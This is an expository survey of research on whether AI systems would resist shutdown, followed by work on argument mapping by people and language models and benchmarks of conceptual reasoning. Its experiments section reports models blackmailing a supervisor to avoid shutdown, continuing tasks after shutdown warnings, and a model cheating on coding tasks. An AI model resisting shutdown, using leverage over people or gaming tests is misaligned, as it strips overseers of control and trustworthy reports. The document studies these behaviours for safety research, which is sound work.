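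According to the Third Theorem, patient agents will give up some of what they value to get the outcome they prefer. If the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it will give up those 50 facts to avoid a shutdown before the second step. More patient agents will give up more. This result is awkward because people want agents patient enough to make long-term investments.

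Thornley argues that if an agent were trained to dislike tampering with the shutdown button, nobody could be confident the dislike was general or strong enough. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, mislead the person about to press it, or build a decoy button. Thornley therefore proposes dropping Completeness, the condition at the centre of his attack on the coherence argument. An agent could then have preferential gaps between runs of different lengths but still prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length.

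Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents to behave this way. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button to delay shutdown. In each grid, the agent played a series of runs without remembering earlier ones. The researchers multiplied its reward by:

0.9^(a − (i − 1)/k)

Here *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen a run of that length, *i* is the number of the current run, and *k* is the number of available lengths. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the short one in its first two runs. On the third, the multiplier is 0.9 for another short run and about 1.11 for a long one. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

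On new grids, these agents collected 74–75% of the coins available for the length they had chosen, 11–18% better than conventionally trained agents. They also scored 0.75–0.77 out of 1 for choosing lengths at random. A language model trained on multiple-choice descriptions of similar grids scored 1.0 and 0.96. A later account of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a harder test, in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama. After training, paying was almost never the most likely choice, but even a 0.23 chance of interfering is far too high for a dangerous system.

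Thorstad objects that random choice wastes opportunities. In one of the grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press the button and collect one worth 4. An agent that presses it half the time averages 3, while one that always presses it gets 4. If the later coin were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100. Both agents would still score 100% for "usefulness", because Cullen and colleagues compare each run only with the best possible run of the same length. They acknowledge that the total value of coins collected would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "usefulness". They chose their measure because an agent that maximises its total will prefer longer runs and may resist shutdown.

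Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely systems are to resist shutdown without this training, and Thorstad doubts that Thornley's theorems show they will. Thorstad's dog drops disgusting things when he asks, although it would rather eat them. Thornley's basic set-up doesn't include such a request. An agent that has been asked to stop may infer that carrying on would be harmful, or may simply care about doing as people ask. If it cares about doing as people ask, it would no longer meet the condition of being indifferent to tampering with the button.

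This objection is right that the model is missing something, but it relies on the premises of the off-switch game. An agent will treat a request as evidence of danger only if it thinks the person knows something it doesn't, and it will obey out of respect only if training has given it enough respect. Thorstad says Thornley needs to argue that agents will lack this belief and respect, but people who want to rely on the off switch need equally good arguments that agents will have them.

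### What power-seeking theorems leave out

Other researchers have tried to prove that resistance is typical. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem of this kind in 2021. As an example, consider a system that values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. It can either shut down permanently or enter a building with nine rooms and stay in one of them forever. If ten different rewards are assigned at random to shutdown and the nine rooms, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a tenth of the possible arrangements. In the rest, the system does best by staying on. More generally, the theorem shows that under most arrangements of the rewards, it is best to keep more options open, which shutdown prevents.

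"Most" here refers to arrangements of rewards, not to systems that people are likely to build. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) points out that designers don't assign rewards at random. The counting argument for schemers had the same gap. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar made the missing premise explicit in 2023 by assuming that a system is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that leads to the best behaviour in training, regardless of how the system would behave elsewhere.

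The premise looks implausible once it is made explicit. Thorstad compares it to supposing that a person who has never seen an unattended albino snake is as likely to steal it as to walk away. People apply what they have learned about theft and other snakes, and AI models also apply lessons from familiar cases to new ones, though imperfectly. Because of that imperfection, the danger could be real even if the premise is false.

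Thorstad also uses the theorem's own implications to challenge it. Suppose designers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a system can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. Perhaps designers could then solve the problem by telling systems about Dreamland. More plausibly, a capable system would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what the system would do.

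The theorem's use of "power" is also a problem, because a system counts as having more power when it is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. A system devoted to saving whales would want power in this sense without wanting to control anybody. Turner had admitted in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* that one link he had shown between power and useful subgoals was "a bit tautological", because both depended on the same variable. Turner and colleagues conjecture that their agents would take resources from others, but Thorstad rightly notes that this needs a separate argument.

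Thorstad's evidence that models would respect human interests is weaker. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it could identify the right answer, but models don't always act on the principles they can state.

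### Experiments on shutdown

In an experiment that Aengus Lynch and colleagues described in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails. It could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is good evidence for the premises about foresight and ability, since the model predicted the shutdown and found a way to try to stop it. It is weaker evidence about how models generally behave, because the researchers had put both the shutdown plan and the affair in the emails.

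Thorstad describes in detail a larger test that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran on 13 models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, it learned that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the most capable models in the test, resisted 88–95% of the time.

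Clearer instructions made models resist shutdown much less often. When the researchers told models to comply with shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interrupted the task, but only 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". These changes bear on the premise that nothing else outweighs the goal, because for most of these models an explicit instruction usually did.

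Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. The models stopped resisting shutdown when the researchers made it clear that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, even when the models were also told that a newer model would replace them. The models also complied every time in a version where shutdown came only after they had finished the maths. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the original resistance came from ambiguous instructions rather than a drive to survive.

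That conclusion is well supported, but it doesn't refute the shutdown argument, which doesn't depend on a drive to survive. If the argument is right, a system will resist when shutdown would interrupt its task and stop resisting when there is nothing left to do. The models behaved this way. The experiments do count against the assumption that a system will put its task ahead of a clear instruction to stop.

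Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from Schlatter's results. Nobody would have come to serious harm in the test, it involved only one task, the resistance came mainly from Grok 4, and better instructions could reduce it. The first two are the most persuasive. The third is true only after the researchers told the models to comply. Before that, all three of the most capable models usually resisted. The fourth shows that developers can fix a problem they have anticipated, but a deployed system may meet conflicts that nobody thought to cover in its instructions. The models tested also date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

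### Disputes about words

Some disagreements in this debate disappear when people define their terms. Soares and colleagues use "corrigible" for an agent that tolerates or assists attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it and any systems it creates. A model that accepts shutdown in a maths test has shown only part of this, because it might still lie about its work or fail to repair a broken shutdown switch.

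"Doesn't resist shutdown" has several meanings. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) applies it to an agent that eventually shuts down, even if it first resists or improperly influences the decision. Carey and Everitt's stricter standard also requires the agent to ensure that people tell it to shut down whenever continuing would do more harm than good. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any response except immediate compliance as a failure, while Schlatter and colleagues counted only successful evasion. A model that looked around the file system and then shut down would fail Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test but pass Schlatter's.

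Thornley and Thorstad also disagree less than it seems. Thornley wants agents that never try to influence whether the button is pressed. Thorstad asks whether agents would ignore a request to stop when carrying on would cause a catastrophe, and he doesn't mind if an agent encourages people to shut it down in such a case. A reader can therefore accept both that Thornley's theorems identify a real engineering problem and that, as Thorstad argues, they don't show a catastrophe is likely.

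The map of the shutdown argument makes it easier to see which premise each experiment tests, and why evidence against a survival drive doesn't refute the argument. It doesn't show how strong a competing preference has to be, or how reliable a person has to be before a system should defer. Finding the one-third threshold in the flight example required putting numbers on the outcomes and calculating.

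## How reliably can people and language models find the premises in a text?

The map of the shutdown argument has six premises, but the prose version stated only one, and the mapper supplied the other five. Another mapper could have supplied different ones, and readers of that map would have judged a slightly different argument. People usually agree about a text's conclusion, but they agree less about how its claims fit together and least about which premises are unstated. Language models can now map short arguments well enough to be useful, but they often misstate premises, and most tests of these models don't measure whether a map would mislead its reader.

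### How far human mappers agree

Van Gelder remarks that philosophers and other people trained in analysing arguments can find even a short text difficult to map. Computer scientists have measured this difficulty by asking several annotators to mark up the same texts independently and comparing the results. They do this because software that looks for arguments has to learn from texts that people have marked up by hand.

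Annotators will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers usually report a statistic that allows for this, such as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2016) reports that annotators looking for an essay's main claim agreed on 97.9% of sentences. Most sentences in an essay are not its main claim, so the annotators would have agreed about 83% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.979 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.83), or 0.88, which is still high.

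Annotators tend to agree less about which claim supports which than about where the claims are. For *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024), three annotators marked 120 school essays. Their agreement was 0.81 for claims and 0.58 for links on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that allows more than two annotators. The researchers compared links only where at least two annotators had marked roughly the same claims, so most of the drop probably comes from disagreement about the links themselves. The gap was similar for the Chinese essays in *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025), with a kappa of 0.95 for where each claim begins and ends and 0.68 for the relations between claims. Agreement was lower for students' reviews of one another's business plans, where *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in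 German* (2020) reports 0.57 for claims and 0.49 for links.

These annotators only had to mark what was on the page. In *A Corpus of Deep Argumentative Structures as an Explanation to Argumentative Relations* (2017), two annotators had to explain why one claim supported or opposed another, by choosing a pattern of reasoning and filling in its blanks. Their explanations matched in 125 of 270 cases (46%), without correcting for chance agreement. Some of the mismatches were two ways of making the same point. For one argument about punishment, one annotator named innocent people as the good thing at stake, while the other named the conviction of innocent people as the bad thing at stake. But when the annotators reviewed each other's explanations in the cases where they differed, each accepted fewer than four in ten.

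In *Content Analysis of Argumentation Structures*, Cacean argues that better instructions can't remove all of this disagreement. Annotators may differ about what a sentence means, how finely to divide the text, or which claim a reason is meant to support. Stricter rules can force them to agree, but perhaps only by making them ignore something that matters. Cacean would instead treat each person's map as a random draw from the maps that all trained annotators might produce, much as a physicist treats repeated measurements. On this view, a reader needs at least two independently made maps to get even a rough idea of how much a map depends on who drew it.

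### Two reconstructions of one text

Betz and Richardson (2021), in *DeepA2*, give an example of a text with more than one good reconstruction. The text claims that destroying human embryos is unethical, and the basic reason it gives is that intentionally killing innocent human beings is wrong. One reconstruction, slightly reworded, is:

1. Killing innocent human beings is wrong.
2. A human embryo is an innocent human being. (Hidden)
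3. Therefore, killing a human embryo is wrong.

Another is:

1. Killing innocent human beings is wrong.
2. If killing innocent human beings is wrong, so is killing a human embryo. (Hidden)
3. Therefore, killing a human embryo is wrong.

Both versions are valid and fit the text, and Betz and Richardson call them equally legitimate, but the first is more useful to someone judging the argument. Most of the dispute is about whether an embryo is a human being in the sense that matters morally. The first version puts that claim on its own line, while the second includes it in a conditional that a hurried reader might accept without noticing the claim.

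Both versions also leave out the word "intentionally". Without it, the reconstructed first premise implies that a driver who kills a pedestrian in an unavoidable accident has done wrong. A reader could refute the premise with that case and mistakenly think they had refuted the author.

Betz and Richardson want a reconstruction both to be a good argument by logical standards and to account for the text. These aims often conflict. In another of their examples, the text argues that animal experiments in psychology face a dilemma. If the animal is not like us, there is no reason to do the experiment, and if it is like us, we ought not to do to it what would be outrageous to do to a person. The reconstruction changes "there is no reason to do it" to "it is wrong to do it", which makes the argument valid. But a pointless experiment is wrong only if something about it is bad, such as the animal's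 suffering, and that premise is missing from the reconstruction.

One remedy is for the mapper to draft a reconstruction, reread the text with the draft in mind, and then correct the draft. Betz and Richardson had a language model imitate this procedure, and it reconstructed the arguments in difficult texts better this way than in one step.

### Premises that add nothing

A mapper who can't find the missing premise can always invent one. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, point to one that could be added to any argument: "If these premises are true, so is the conclusion." Adding it makes the argument valid. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, give the everyday example "The weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella." They suggest the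 unstated rule "If the weather report predicts rain, one should take an umbrella." Anyone who doubted the original step will doubt this rule for the same reasons, and adding the rule doesn't help identify them.

The Rabbit and Holding Hands rules don't prevent this. In the library letter, a mapper could add the premise "If people who work from Monday to Saturday can use the library only when it opens on Sundays, it should open on Sundays." Every significant term now appears twice, so the argument passes both rules, but the reader learns nothing from the added premise.

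Brun and Betz (2016), in *Analysing Practical Argumentation*, suggest a better approach to arguments that rely on a questionable type of inference, which is to add a general premise that people can criticise. The premise that the library should do whatever it takes to let everyone in is general, so the night-shift reply could serve as an objection to it. The empty premise applies only to Sundays, so the reply would not have counted against it.

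Brun and Betz also warn against writing down everything an author takes for granted. Someone who claims that the world can no longer keep warming below two degrees assumes that this was once possible. People who think it is still possible assume the same, so adding this assumption to the map would only give readers another box to consider.

When several premises would fill a gap, most textbooks recommend the principle of charity, which is to choose the reading that makes the argument as strong and plausible as possible. Brun and Betz note that weakening the conclusion can be more charitable than adding a premise. For example, the letter-writer may have meant only that the library should open on Sundays if the town can afford it.

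People disagree about how charitably to interpret an argument. The philosopher Trudy Govier, in *A New Approach to Charity*, defends a moderate version of charity and finds that most textbooks recommend a stronger one. In *A Dialogic Exercise*, the character Charmides defends the strong version by arguing that we analyse an argument to find out whether its conclusion is true. If so, a reader should feel free to add evidence and better reasons, which is now known as steelmanning. This makes sense for someone trying to answer a question such as whether AI systems will resist shutdown, but not for someone deciding whether to trust a particular writer's reasoning, because the repairs hide the writer's mistakes.

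### How a program maps a text

Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, describe a program that divides mapping into small tasks and gives each one to a language model. In one of their examples, a teacher will have to pass every student, because any who failed would drop out and the college's board doesn't want to lose the fees. It might be different if the college put academic merit first, but the director has told staff that the finances are the absolute priority this semester. The program works roughly like this:

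1. It picks out the passages that contribute to the argument, merges any that make the same point, and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone.
2. It identifies the main conclusion, that the teacher must pass everyone.
3. It asks which passages support or attack that conclusion, then asks the same about each of those passages, and finally finds a place for any left over.
4. It decides which premises are co-premises and which are independent reasons.
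5. It adds hidden premises. For the college, it added that the board will take steps to stop students failing, and that the teacher has to do what the board wants.
6. It separates objections to a claim from objections to an inference.
7. It removes redundant links and draws the map.

The third step is close to the procedure that Whately taught his students in the 1820s.

The researchers tested the program on 42 arguments from a textbook, most not much longer than the library letter. It found the right conclusion 92.5% of the time. About 80% of the passages it marked were also in the textbook's diagrams, and it found 73% of the passages in those diagrams. Where there were enough matching passages to compare, 81% of its links were right. Two people gave its hidden premises an average rating of 2.86 out of 3.

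The published examples are more repetitive than that rating suggests. The conclusion of one argument is that some thieves must have escaped down the short corridor, because the guard in the long one saw nothing and is too professional to have fallen asleep. The program added five hidden premises, nearly all of them versions of the claim that a good guard would have been awake and noticed the thieves. In another map, it added the same sentence twice.

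The program did better with an argument that beavers must have divine help, because they build excellent dams without centuries of accumulated knowledge. It added the unstated premise that if neither nature nor culture can explain an animal's complex behaviour, the correct explanation is divine inspiration. Most readers who reject the argument will want to object to that premise.

The program did much worse on longer texts. On a standard collection of student essays, it scored 0.4 out of 100 for finding links, while an older, specially trained system scored 56. Pirozelli and colleagues blame the scoring, which counted a passage as wrong if it began or ended even slightly out of place. This explains much of the failure, but even when they gave the program the correct passages, it scored only 23, less than half the score of the older system, which had to find the passages itself. The essays'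 annotation rules may account for some of the remaining gap. Even so, the textbook results are a poor guide to how well the program would map a long essay about AI. Its maps also varied a lot from one run to the next, and it couldn't handle a conclusion that the author had left unstated. The researchers used GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and newer models may do better.

### Valid but unfaithful

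A valid reconstruction can still misrepresent the original argument, so an automatic check of validity isn't enough to judge it. Ryu and colleagues studied an earlier program in which a language model rewrote an argument, translated it into symbolic logic, and tried again until a solver found it valid and a model judged it faithful to the text. All of the resulting reconstructions were valid, but when the researchers had GPT-5.2 check them more closely, it found misstated premises in 44%, unneeded premises in 48%, and essential premises missing in 20%. A typical misstatement turned the claim that one medicine reduces cold symptoms into the claim that all medicines do. The program also turned 81% of inductive arguments, which offer evidence for a conclusion without guaranteeing it, into arguments meant to prove it.

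The researchers' new program checks separately for misstated, missing and unneeded premises. It also looks for fallacies before it starts reconstructing an argument, so that it can reproduce rather than repair them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each method's reconstructions with the new program's, and a human expert agreed with 89% of a sample of Claude's choices.

| Method | Valid | Judged more faithful than the new program, leaving out ties |
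|---|---|---|
| New program | 100% | – |
| Earlier program | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted directly | 81% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted directly | 61% | 48% |

The earlier program's reconstructions were always valid but by far the least faithful. GPT-5.2 on its own was about as faithful as the new program, although a fifth of GPT-5.2's reconstructions were invalid. The new program's perfect validity also means little, because for inductive arguments it just adds the premise that the evidence is enough for the conclusion.

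GPT-5.2 classified an average of 41% of the premises in the new program's reconstructions as hidden. The figure was 38% for ordinary arguments written by language models, and between 42% and 52% for arguments from debating handbooks, a debate website and the *New York Times*. Mappers may therefore have slightly less to guess when a model wrote the argument.

There is another risk in telling a language model that a conclusion follows, because the model will probably supply connecting steps whether or not the author had any. Feng and Hunter's program tells a model whether a claim follows from a premise or contradicts it, and prompts it for the steps in between. This is a reasonable way to spell out a connection that is already known, but someone judging an argument doesn't know in advance whether the conclusion follows.

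### Reading the text or knowing the argument

Famous arguments are a poor test of mapping, because they may be in a model's training data. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on arguments from three articles in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Each question included the relevant passage. Some questions gave the premises and asked for the conclusion, and others did the reverse.

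The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (how much of what the model listed was right) and recall (how much of the right answer it listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.51. They did better than these scores suggest, because a model that lists the right conclusion along with two wrong ones has an F1 of only 0.5 (a recall of 1 and a precision of one third), and models often listed between three and six conclusions. When the researchers told the models how many premises to find, Claude Opus 4.5's score for finding premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66, but someone mapping an unfamiliar essay wouldn't know that number.

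Removing the passage barely lowered the models' scores for finding conclusions, and it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models already knew the arguments. But the models still had the premises and may have worked out the conclusions from them. Either way, the scores are weak evidence that models can extract an argument from a text they have never seen.

The reference answers have problems too. A single model wrote them, and human reviewers removed some bad ones. One that remains says that causing something intrinsically bad is wrong *unless* something overrides this, and concludes that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain. The conclusion doesn't follow because it ignores the "unless". The model that marked the answers agreed only moderately with a human marker (a kappa of 0.52), and nobody has tested how well people would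 do at the task. Human annotators often disagree, so people might also score well below 1.

### Maps that models draw of their own reasoning

A model that maps its own answer doesn't have to interpret somebody else's text. *Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat program that does this in one of four forms: a set of logical formulas linked by rules of inference, a network of probabilities, a set of arguments for and against with a confidence for each, or a Toulmin-style diagram. Other models then vote on the map. At the medium setting, three models vote, and if most reject the map, the answering model can try up to twice to repair it. The program displays the final version even if it fails the vote.

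In the researchers' demonstration, someone asks whether to accept a fourth peer-review request this month. Two judges reject the first map because its supporting reasons aren't connected to the conclusion. The repaired map gives accepting a rating of 40%. When the user raises the confidence that they have time from 0.60 to 0.90, the rating rises to 52%, then to 63% after the model responds to the change. Adjusting confidence in this way lets people dispute one premise without arguing about the whole answer, but it also lets them steer the model towards the answer they wanted.

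The researchers tested whether drawing a map makes answers worse by switching off the judges and comparing each form of map with ordinary written reasoning. They used questions about how a passage continues (HellaSwag), expert-level academic questions (HLE), and questions that need several unstated steps (StrategyQA).

| Model and test | Written reasoning | Least accurate form of map | Most accurate form of map |
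|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, HellaSwag | 90.0% | 86.5% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, HLE | 20.2% | 16.2% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, StrategyQA | 84.6% | 79.5% | 85.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, HellaSwag | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, HLE | 25.6% | 25.6% | 28.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, StrategyQA | 84.6% | 82.8% | 84.3% |

Claude answered almost as accurately with maps as without them. DeepSeek's StrategyQA score fell by about five points with two of the four forms of map, so the choice of form can matter. These scores measure only the answers, though, and a model can give the right answer with a bad map. Nowak and colleagues say that a map shows the model's stated reasoning rather than its internal computation, and that they have not yet checked the judges against human raters. They plan to test whether the maps help people spot planted errors.

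*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a simpler program for yes-or-no questions, such as whether Ukraine will join the EU before 2030. A model produces arguments for and against, and users can change its confidence in each argument or add arguments of their own. Each claim gets the same number of arguments on both sides, so the map looks balanced even when one side has a much stronger case. The paper reports no tests with users.

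With Vink, Kim and colleagues' *GroundWork* (2026), people and a model build a map together from a set of documents. The model can suggest changes, but only the user can accept them. In one of the designers' examples, the map is about whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. It contains 16 pieces of evidence for and 4 against, but 12 of the 16 come from studies of mice. The argument needs the premise that what works in mice will work in people, which none of the papers states. The program marks this premise as inferred, so the researcher can see that it isn't a finding. In the clinical trial, 28% of patients responded to the combination with the new drug, compared with 36% for the existing treatment alone.

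Vink and colleagues showed the program to four professionals, who recognized its categories from their own work. The professionals pointed out that knowing a piece of evidence supports a claim doesn't tell you how much weight to give it. A lawyer gives more weight to a Supreme Court ruling than to a lower court's, and an immunologist discounts papers that haven't been peer-reviewed. A data analyst worried about letting the program sort documents, because the analyst came to understand them by sorting them. The demonstrations were guided, lasted about an hour and had no comparison group, so they are evidence about what experts want from a map, but not about whether it improves their judgment.

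*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) lists what researchers still need to measure, including how easily people can find and correct mistakes in argument maps and whether checking a map takes longer than doing the work without one.

### Which mapping errors would mislead a judge?

Some errors would change a reader's verdict and others would not. The table gives examples from the library letter.

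| Error | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A passage starts or ends in the wrong place | The box about revising includes "think of the teenagers" | None |
| Unneeded premise | Teenagers revise best on Sundays | False alarm, if the premise is false |
| Premise too strong | Nobody can use the library unless it opens on Sundays | False alarm |
| Premise too weak | Some people would find Sundays convenient | Missed flaw, because the Thursday evenings no longer count against it |
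| Independent reasons drawn as co-premises | The workers and the teenagers form one reason | False alarm, because an objection about the workers seems to defeat both |
| Co-premises drawn as independent reasons | "Teenagers need a quiet place" stands alone | Missed flaw, because it seems to survive even if the library is noisy |
| Gap repaired without saying so | A survey shows that the library is quiet on Sundays | Missed flaw |

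Benchmarks that require exact matches heavily penalise the first error, even though that error hardly matters. Unneeded premises are common but fairly easy to deal with, since a reader can cross one out and check whether the argument still works. The same test often exposes a wrong link.

Misstated premises and silent repairs are the most serious errors because a map that contains them can still look good. Readers of the numbered versions of the embryo argument can't tell that the author wrote "intentionally" unless they go back to the text. Checking the text is easier if each box quotes the author and the map marks every premise that the mapper added. Pirozelli and colleagues' diagrams show hidden premises in grey, and *GroundWork* links extracted claims to their sources. When time is short, a reader should first check words such as "all", "only", "probably" and "unless", since changing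 one of them can make a premise much easier or harder to believe.

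## Would mapping help people judge alignment arguments written by AI?

Mapping would probably help people judge a short alignment argument written by an AI, provided that the AI didn't also draw the map. It would help much less with a long safety assessment, which can contain one false step among hundreds of true ones. Both conclusions are inferences from related work. The closest measurements are of how well experts and language models judge single objections without maps.

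### Arguments that nobody can test

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people check it. For some research, they only have to see whether a number has gone up, such as a model's score at predicting text. In ordinary science, they can run experiments or check proofs. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debates, they can only think and argue, and they never get to see the answer. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense because physicists could test its predictions.

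Some alignment research is conceptual in this sense, including plans for controlling systems that don't exist yet and theories of what an agent is. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating such work, because disagreements in these fields are widespread and long-lasting. He is more hopeful about how well people judge individual contributions, since philosophers often agree that an objection is strong even when they disagree about the larger question.

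When the author is an AI, readers also lose some of the evidence they usually rely on. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, readers often know that a human colleague is honestly trying to get the answer right, but this may be harder to know about an AI.

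In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe how AI research could mislead people even if no AI is trying to deceive them. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much we can learn from a laboratory test of honesty about a system in everyday use. If developers train AI researchers to win human approval, the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Reviewers may not even think to look for some of them. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

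Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system first.

Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument, not a measurement. They cite only failures that people caught, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. These cases show that models sometimes produce misleading work, but not how often reviewers miss it.

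### Rating one objection at a time

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, present LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset for measuring skill at conceptual reasoning on questions whose right answers are unknown. It pairs texts that defend a position, on subjects including AI safety, decision theory and ethics, with objections to those texts. People can judge such an objection without knowing whether the position is right. For example, nobody can currently settle whether utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, is the right moral theory, but people can see that an objection about infinite amounts of well-being hardly affects a writer who defended the theory only for finite amounts. By August 2026, when Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues published *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning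 Index*, the dataset contained 560 positions, 1,461 objections and 2,140 expert ratings.

One of the positions, slightly reworded, claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

It is a mistake to object that the first premise already contains an "ought", because the premise only reports a belief, and somebody who thinks there are no moral truths could accept it. A better objection is that the second premise introduces the "ought". If Aunt Dahlia has moral beliefs, anyone who claims that all her beliefs are true is making a moral claim. The table shows how Cooper rated both objections on the seven criteria, and how Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated the mistaken one.

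| Criterion | What the rater judges | Mistaken objection (Cooper) | Mistaken objection (Claude Opus 4) | Better objection (Cooper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes those claims | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Correctness | How much of the objection is true | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
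| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The argument was already a numbered list, so separating the premises did not prevent the model's mistake. The Rabbit Rule might even encourage the same mistake in people. A reader who asks where the "ought" in the conclusion came from will find the word in the first premise and may stop checking there.

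Centrality multiplied by strength gives the proportion of the position that an objection refutes. Suppose a writer argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z is true if either is, so Z has a 75% chance. Refuting X completely would lower Z to 50%, a loss of a third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 0.33. An objection that only halves the probability of X has a strength of 0.5, and the product is about 0.17. Calculating the effect on Z directly gives the same result, since Z falls from 75% to 62.5%, a loss of a sixth.

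### How far the experts agree

Cooper and Oesterheld both rated 209 of the objections. To compare ratings, Cooper and colleagues average the differences between them, giving half the weight to the overall score. The average difference between Oesterheld's ratings and Cooper's first ratings was 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 tests, the average difference from Cooper's ratings was 0.208.

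The team looked more closely at 52 objections. Four people rated all of them, and two more rated some. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, with instructions to change a rating only for a reason, not because others disagreed. By the end, nearly every large disagreement had shrunk to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters.

Three disagreements remained large. One was over an objection in an argument about whether lack of money makes people less free or only less able to use their freedom. The objector compared someone born without legs to someone whose government removes their legs at birth, and found it odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Raters' overall scores for this objection ran from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how persuasive they found the comparison. Another was over a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic mix, by moving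 households if necessary. Scores for the objection that people have a right to choose where they live ran from 0.13 to 0.70, because raters disagreed about how far the proposal had already taken the loss of that choice into account.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The LMCA team estimates that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because expert ratings are noisy. In August 2026 the best models were well below this, but the team loosely expected them to approach it within about a year.

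LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Two other tests make up 20% each:

- ACCoRD checks whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. For example, it asks one copy of a model for the probability of A and another copy for the probability of A and B together, which can't be higher. The index uses 567 such checks that the researchers approved by hand.
- DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions with correct answers about decision theory, such as how to act when dealing with a near copy of oneself.

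An ideal judge would score about (0.6 × 85) + (0.2 × 100) + (0.2 × 100), or 91. Claude Opus 5 had the top score in August 2026, 73.6. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the DTBench questions right, so most of the room for improvement is in judging arguments and being consistent. The consistency test is especially relevant to premise decomposition, because an inconsistent model's probabilities for a list of premises are unreliable.

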